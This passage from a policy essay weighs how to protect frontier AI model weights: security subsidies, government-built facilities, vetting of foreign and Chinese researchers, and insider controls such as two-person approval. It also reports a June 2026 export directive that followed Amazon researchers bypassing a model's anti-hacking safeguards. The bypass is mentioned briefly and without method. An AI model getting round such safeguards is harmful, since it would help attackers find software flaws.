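In the bottom row of the earlier table, a theft by somebody other than China costs the country $80 billion, and the $1 billion package cuts the yearly chance of it by two percentage points. The package therefore reduces the country's expected loss by $1.6 billion a year. If only $10 billion of the loss from a theft would fall on the company, the package reduces the company's expected loss by $0.2 billion, so the company will not buy it. A subsidy of a little over $0.8 billion would make the package worth buying, and everyone else would avoid an expected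 loss of $1.4 billion. With those numbers, the subsidy would be a good use of public money even if China were no threat at all.

Nevo's other reason for expecting companies to spend too little is competition, and Anthropic's change of policy is an example. According to GovAI, the company argued that some of its old commitments made sense only if others matched them, because a careful company that fell behind would do less good for safety. This argument suits Anthropic's interests, but one would expect a sincere company to make it too. Only a rule that bound every company would show whether Anthropic was sincere.

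AI companies can underinvest in security without neglecting it. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft SL5 standard, and the task force's technical group had grown to 100 people by March 2026. But contributing to a standard costs much less than following it, and according to the draft, the people it thanks do not necessarily endorse it.

### Public money, guidelines and law

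Nevo proposes that the government pay for what no single company would build. The government would start with a feasibility study, then build small pilot facilities that run models without training them, and then work with industry to build full-scale SL5 data centres. The government would own these and partnerships would operate them, much like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. He also wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's cyber command to test important AI systems by attacking them every quarter, with quick repairs required for any weaknesses they find. Regular attacks would show what security level a company had reached better than policies would.

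The pilot is by far the cheapest part and does not commit anyone to the rest. In August 2026, RAND was still urging others to begin detailed design and prototyping, so the project had not got far. Fist and colleagues would keep the pilot separate from the data centre they want for testing verification equipment, because some of that equipment could give attackers another way in, so a government that wanted both would have to pay for two buildings.

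Guidelines have advanced slightly faster than funding, but none of them are binding on companies. The administration's AI Action Plan pointed towards federal guidelines for protecting weights in July 2025, and 13 months later Fist and colleagues were still asking for them. NIST (2026), the government's standards institute, published an agenda for a 23 July workshop listing talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the draft for SL5 and a framework for data centre security from the government's AI testing centre. NIST has also issued a first public draft of its own guidance, which builds on earlier work on securing supercomputers.

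Such guidance would fill a gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a study from another Washington think tank, found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for training AI. A company can therefore pass a respectable audit and still have little idea how hard its weights would be to steal.

California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but publishing a framework falls far short of reaching SL4. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require companies to report serious safety incidents to the government within 72 hours. IAPS suggests that the government use federal contracts to require incident reports and discourage data centre builders from buying Chinese components. Incident reports would help against any attacker, but discouraging Chinese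 components is aimed at China and would be harder to defend if China turned out to be a sincere partner.

Thiergart suggested rewarding companies that reach a given security level with something other than money, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. On the Carnegie Endowment's figures, opening a 100-megawatt data centre a year earlier in return for better security would gain its owner over $500 million, and Congress would not have to appropriate any of it. The public would still lose out if the exemptions harmed the neighbours or if the data centre took a place in the grid queue that a hospital or factory had been waiting for.

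## What security costs foreign researchers and the labs that employ them

Many of the people who build American AI come from abroad, a large share of them from China. A company that fears Chinese spies could bar Chinese nationals, or all foreigners, from its best models. This would need no new buildings and very little equipment, but it could drive away some of the researchers who gave the company its lead, and a few of them would probably go to work for Chinese competitors.

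### How much American AI depends on researchers from China

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 leading researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. The names came from an older study that looked up all 675 authors on 175 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2019, a top AI conference. By late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. Forty-one of those who stayed worked for companies, mostly large ones such as Google, Meta and Nvidia.

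With a sample of 100, the true share leaving for China could plausibly be between about 5% and 18%. Still, the result is close to the historical pattern, in which around 90% of Chinese researchers who came for a doctorate stayed long term.

In the 2019 sample, 27% of the researchers at American institutions had a first degree from China, almost as many as the 31% with one from the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of these people have since become citizens or permanent residents, so a ban on foreigners would not affect all of them.

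More recently, Damien Ma and Yang Binyi of Carnegie China studied 10,280 authors of NeurIPS 2025 papers. According to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), 41% of them worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. Among those with a first degree from China, 69% worked there, up from 57%. But people with Chinese first degrees also made up a larger share of the researchers working in the United States, by four percentage points, so American AI came to depend more on them.

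The same figures set an upper limit on that dependence. Authors with a first degree from China made up 57% of the sample, and 31% of these worked outside China, or about 18% of all authors. Even if that entire 18% worked in the United States, they would make up about half of the researchers there.

The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reported another finding from the study, that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had "made the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* took this to mean one researcher who had moved from the United States to China. The figure seems to compare the people living in each country, not the moves made in one year, so it doesn't show that hardly anyone leaves the United States. IANS also noted that many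 of the researchers had decided where to work or study years earlier, before the latest American visa restrictions.

These studies cover people who publish, but frontier companies keep much of their research private. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by Khawam and Schnabel, says company-level figures are not public. It cites a finding from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Details about individual companies occasionally emerge. When Meta named the first 11 researchers of its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, all were immigrants and seven had been born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

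Even when few researchers leave, the loss can be large. One of the ten who left for China was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned home to found Moonshot AI. The others included another founder and two leaders at large technology companies.

### The June 2026 directive

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government applied a nationality rule to Anthropic, a frontier AI company. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software flaws.

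On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users.

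The government's stated concern was misuse of the models, not theft of their weights. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the risk, replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. The administration said that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

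On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees, and a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

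More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the government to lift the restrictions, and a customer with employees in Canada had sued. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these legal powers against every foreign person regardless of country. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order in advance and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

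The episode shows a lot about the burden of nationality rules but almost nothing about the burden of protecting weights. Limiting outgoing data or letting fewer people access the weights file would not have affected customers. The order also would not have stopped a thief, since a hacker who breaks into a server bypasses nationality checks. Country-based rules for customers are easy to get around even without hacking. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* describes reports that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which current export law allowed.

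A company could apply a nationality rule to its staff more easily than to its customers, because it knows who its employees are. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that such controls can also cover foreign employees who use a model indirectly, such as through coding tools or automated agents. At a company that builds its tools on its own best model, barred employees might be unable to do most of their work.

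Lutnick's reversal applied only to those two models. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

### The argument from coercion

The best reason for limits on Chinese nationals is that Beijing could coerce them, whatever their loyalties. In a letter published in April 2026, Senators Grassley and Banks cited a 2025 report that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of national policy. According to the report, Chinese people abroad who work on frontier AI have also come under pressure, and those with relatives or money in China are especially vulnerable. An engineer with no wish to help Beijing might still copy a file if an official had visited his parents, and a background check done before that visit couldn't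 detect the threat.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 adds to the worry because it requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The senators also mentioned rewards, such as salaries and laboratory space, for researchers who bring their knowledge back to China.

They asked each company how many Chinese nationals had access to weights and which roles, if any, it considered too sensitive for Chinese nationals to hold. They did not demand a ban, but a company that had kept every role open to Chinese nationals would have had to say so to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

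The argument that China could coerce researchers through their relatives depends on where those relatives live, and citizenship is a poor guide to that. An American citizen with parents in Shanghai is as exposed as a Chinese colleague with parents there, and more exposed than one whose whole family lives in California. A rule for foreign persons would also miss permanent residents, however many relatives they had in China. A rule covering everyone with family in China would fit the argument better, but it would treat many American citizens as suspects because of their ancestry.

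If China were a sincere partner, the argument would be weaker but would not disappear, because its security services might still spy.

### Lost talent and the record of earlier suspicion

Nationality limits also leave most potential insider threats in place. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, two of Moscow's most damaging spies in American intelligence, were both born in the United States and had passed their agencies' security checks. An employee with debts or a grudge could be of any nationality. The case of Linwei Ding supports checking employees' outside business interests at least as strongly as it supports checking their citizenship.

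A company-wide ban could also slow research enough to cancel the benefit. Suppose it covered a fifth of a company's researchers, half of them left, and research slowed by 10%. By the earlier rule of multiplying research speed by the chance of avoiding theft, the ban would have to cut a 30% chance of theft to about 22% to offset the slowdown. If the chance were 10% without the ban, the ban would have to eliminate it. Hiring replacements would reduce the loss over time, but researchers who left for a Chinese competitor could take algorithmic insights with them.

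In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, Simon (2026) writes that over four decades the United States has attracted strong students from China and kept many of them during their most productive years. He thinks the debate about whether American universities trained China's talent overlooks how much the United States gained.

The closest precedent for treating Chinese researchers as a security risk is the China Initiative, which the first Trump administration began in 2018. Prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges, according to Navy Times (2026). Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Engineers and researchers also described customs officers confiscating and searching electronic devices.

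It is harder to say how many scientists left because of this. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that thousands of Chinese researchers are leaving, but it dates the trend to the 2010s and lists larger Chinese research budgets among the causes. The 87 AI researchers who stayed did so through most of the Initiative, a pandemic and several visa disputes. They had established careers and may have been less likely to leave under pressure than people in other fields.

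Suspicion may do more to deter people who have not yet come to the United States. The share of China's graduates who work in China rose by 12 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, and Ma and Yang think better jobs at home and barriers to entering the United States probably both contributed. Ma said that pay in China was fairly close to Silicon Valley levels. Some of the barriers are unrelated to security at AI companies. *China in Transition*, from the Japanese research institute RIETI, mentions shorter visas for science students and a new $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. If the government wanted AI companies to keep both their weights and their researchers, lowering that fee might help more than any change to the companies' own rules.

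### Vetting people according to their access

Khawam and Schnabel want companies to vet people according to how much harm they could do with their access. They base this on the technology control plan, a written procedure that defence contractors and chipmakers have used for decades to employ foreigners without breaking export law. The plan covers physical and information security, staff screening, training and regular self-checks. It also requires management's commitment. An AI company would sort its jobs by sensitivity, then vet people for each job accordingly.

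| Access | Check |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | Immigration status, and a search of government lists of restricted people |
| Using unreleased models, or testing models for help with weapons or hacking | A review of "substantive contacts": regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other signs of risk |
| Moving raw weights or switching off a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting, and the factors the government weighs for security clearances, such as foreign influence and money troubles |

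The company would also record employees' prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs. In other industries, recording who opened which file is enough, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in any file.

Some people would still need a government licence. Export law exempts nationals of some partner countries for certain technology, but has no comparable exemption for Chinese nationals. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. The rules for weapons technology are stricter, and the government's policy is to refuse these licences to Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel therefore expect companies would have to exclude Chinese nationals from some tests of whether a model can help make weapons, but not from the models in general.

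This system is fairer than a ban because it considers conduct and applies the same questions to everyone in the same job. It would still burden people from China the most. A researcher who flies home every year and calls her mother every week can show the same pattern of travel and contact as a spy, so much would depend on whether reviewers could tell them apart. David Cattler, who used to run the Pentagon agency that screens people for clearances, told Navy Times that automated vetting tools should help human analysts judge context and intent, not decide for them.

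State law can also hinder vetting. California, where most frontier companies have their headquarters, requires an employer who hires an outside investigator to tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. A specialist in economic espionage told the Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because nobody wants to give a counterintelligence assessment to the person it covers. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state rules for a few defined jobs.

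The first suggestion would require the government's help. In early June 2026, section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence chief and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies, which "may" include help with personnel vetting, threat intelligence and test attacks. The memorandum sets no standard for passing the vetting and gives employees no right to challenge the result. A researcher could lose a job because of a secret recommendation, which is a serious risk given how many of the China Initiative's charges collapsed. Companies and agencies could reduce that risk by offering an independent appeal, in which someone with a security clearance reviews the evidence on the employee's behalf.

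### Controls that apply to everyone

Short access lists and two-person approval avoid much of this difficulty. Requiring a second person also protects employees. An employee under pressure from Chinese officials can truthfully say he cannot copy the weights alone, so threatening his family would achieve less.

This comparison uses invented figures chosen to favour nationality limits. A company lets 100 people work with its weights, and 20 of them are Chinese nationals. Each Chinese national has a one in 500 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, ten times anyone else's. Two-person approval cuts everyone's chance by 90%.

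| Control | People with access | Yearly chance of theft by an insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5.5% |
| Replace the Chinese nationals with others | 100 | 2.0% |
| Shorten the list, with the same mix of nationalities | 30 | 1.7% |
| Two-person approval | 100 | 0.6% |
| Short list and two-person approval | 30 | 0.17% |
| Short list, two-person approval and no Chinese nationals | 30 | 0.06% |

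Even under these harsh assumptions, two-person approval and cutting the list to 30 each reduce risk more than exclusion does. Exclusion removes 3.5 percentage points of risk on its own, but only about 0.11 points once the other two controls are in place.

That small reduction could still be worthwhile if China is hostile. If a theft cost $100 billion, moving six people to other work would save about $110 million a year. If China were a sincere partner that still spied, and a theft cost $5 billion, the same move would save about $5 million a year, or less than $1 million per person moved. Both savings would shrink by almost nine-tenths if Chinese nationals were only twice as likely as others to steal. Nobody has published data that would settle which ratio is right.

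Closing a handful of jobs to Chinese nationals might count as a low-regret policy if the people affected could do equally good work elsewhere in the company. But barring Chinese nationals from the company's models would affect hundreds of researchers, most of whom could not copy the weights anyway.

Universal controls also have gaps. Two people can conspire, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. Like strict compartments, these controls slow down everyone who works with the weights, though they would affect Americans and foreigners equally.

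### China's restrictions on its own experts

China has also been restricting travel by its own AI experts. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China had long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists and heads of state companies, and some AI engineers already had to report their trips. Under the new system, the authorities decide whom to restrict based on each person's importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer.

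China investigated Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and reportedly barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China during the inquiry. According to InfoCom, separate rules allow China to ban citizens from leaving for months or years if they break export controls in ways that threaten its industrial or technological security.

The travel curbs are weak evidence about China's intentions on AI safety. A government preparing for a race would want to keep its experts at home, but so would one that feared AI accidents and wanted to protect its companies' secrets. The curbs do show that Beijing, like Washington, sees expertise as something foreigners might take.

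The curbs may also help American employers. Bloomberg suggested that Chinese engineers with global ambitions might have to choose between staying at home and leaving earlier in their careers. If so, some would leave before they became important enough to be put on the list, and they would need a country willing to take them. A broad American ban would waste the chance to hire them and help Beijing keep its experts in China.

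### What exclusion would cost if China were sincere

If China kept its agreements on AI safety, excluding its nationals would bring less benefit, because a stolen copy of the weights would do less harm. Many of the drawbacks would remain, since the companies would still lose researchers and those researchers would still lose careers.

Restricting researchers' movement would also make safety knowledge harder to share, because some of it is unwritten and passes between people who have worked together. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes a Singapore-based researcher named Li, who said that "what stops moving is the tacit layer" when students and mid-career engineers can no longer cross borders easily. Researchers also carry algorithmic insights, so a hostile China would gain from their movement too. If China were a sincere partner, the United States would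 gain more from exchanging knowledge of how to test and control models, and would have less reason to fear what else researchers carried with them.

American and Chinese officials have discussed sharing methods for testing models, but licensing rules could get in the way. Khawam and Schnabel expect companies to keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons-related tests. That restriction makes sense for tests that could reveal how to build a weapon. But if companies extended it to safety testing in general, they would exclude many of the people best able to explain American methods to Chinese colleagues and Chinese methods to Americans.

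Excluding Chinese researchers could also weaken the American position in talks. The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in *America is still beating China in the AI race* (Noahpinion) that China is more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead, and that pushing out Chinese researchers could squander that lead. This assumes that China cooperates out of calculation. If China sincerely wanted to cooperate, it would need less persuading, but it might take a ban on its citizens as a sign that the United States was not sincere. It would have less reason to object to a short access list that didn't mention nationality, particularly while it was restricting its own experts.

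Excluding foreign researchers is also harder to undo than most security measures. If relations with China improve, a company can relax a limit on outgoing data in an afternoon. But a researcher who has moved to Beijing and built a laboratory there may not want to come back, and China's travel rules might prevent it.
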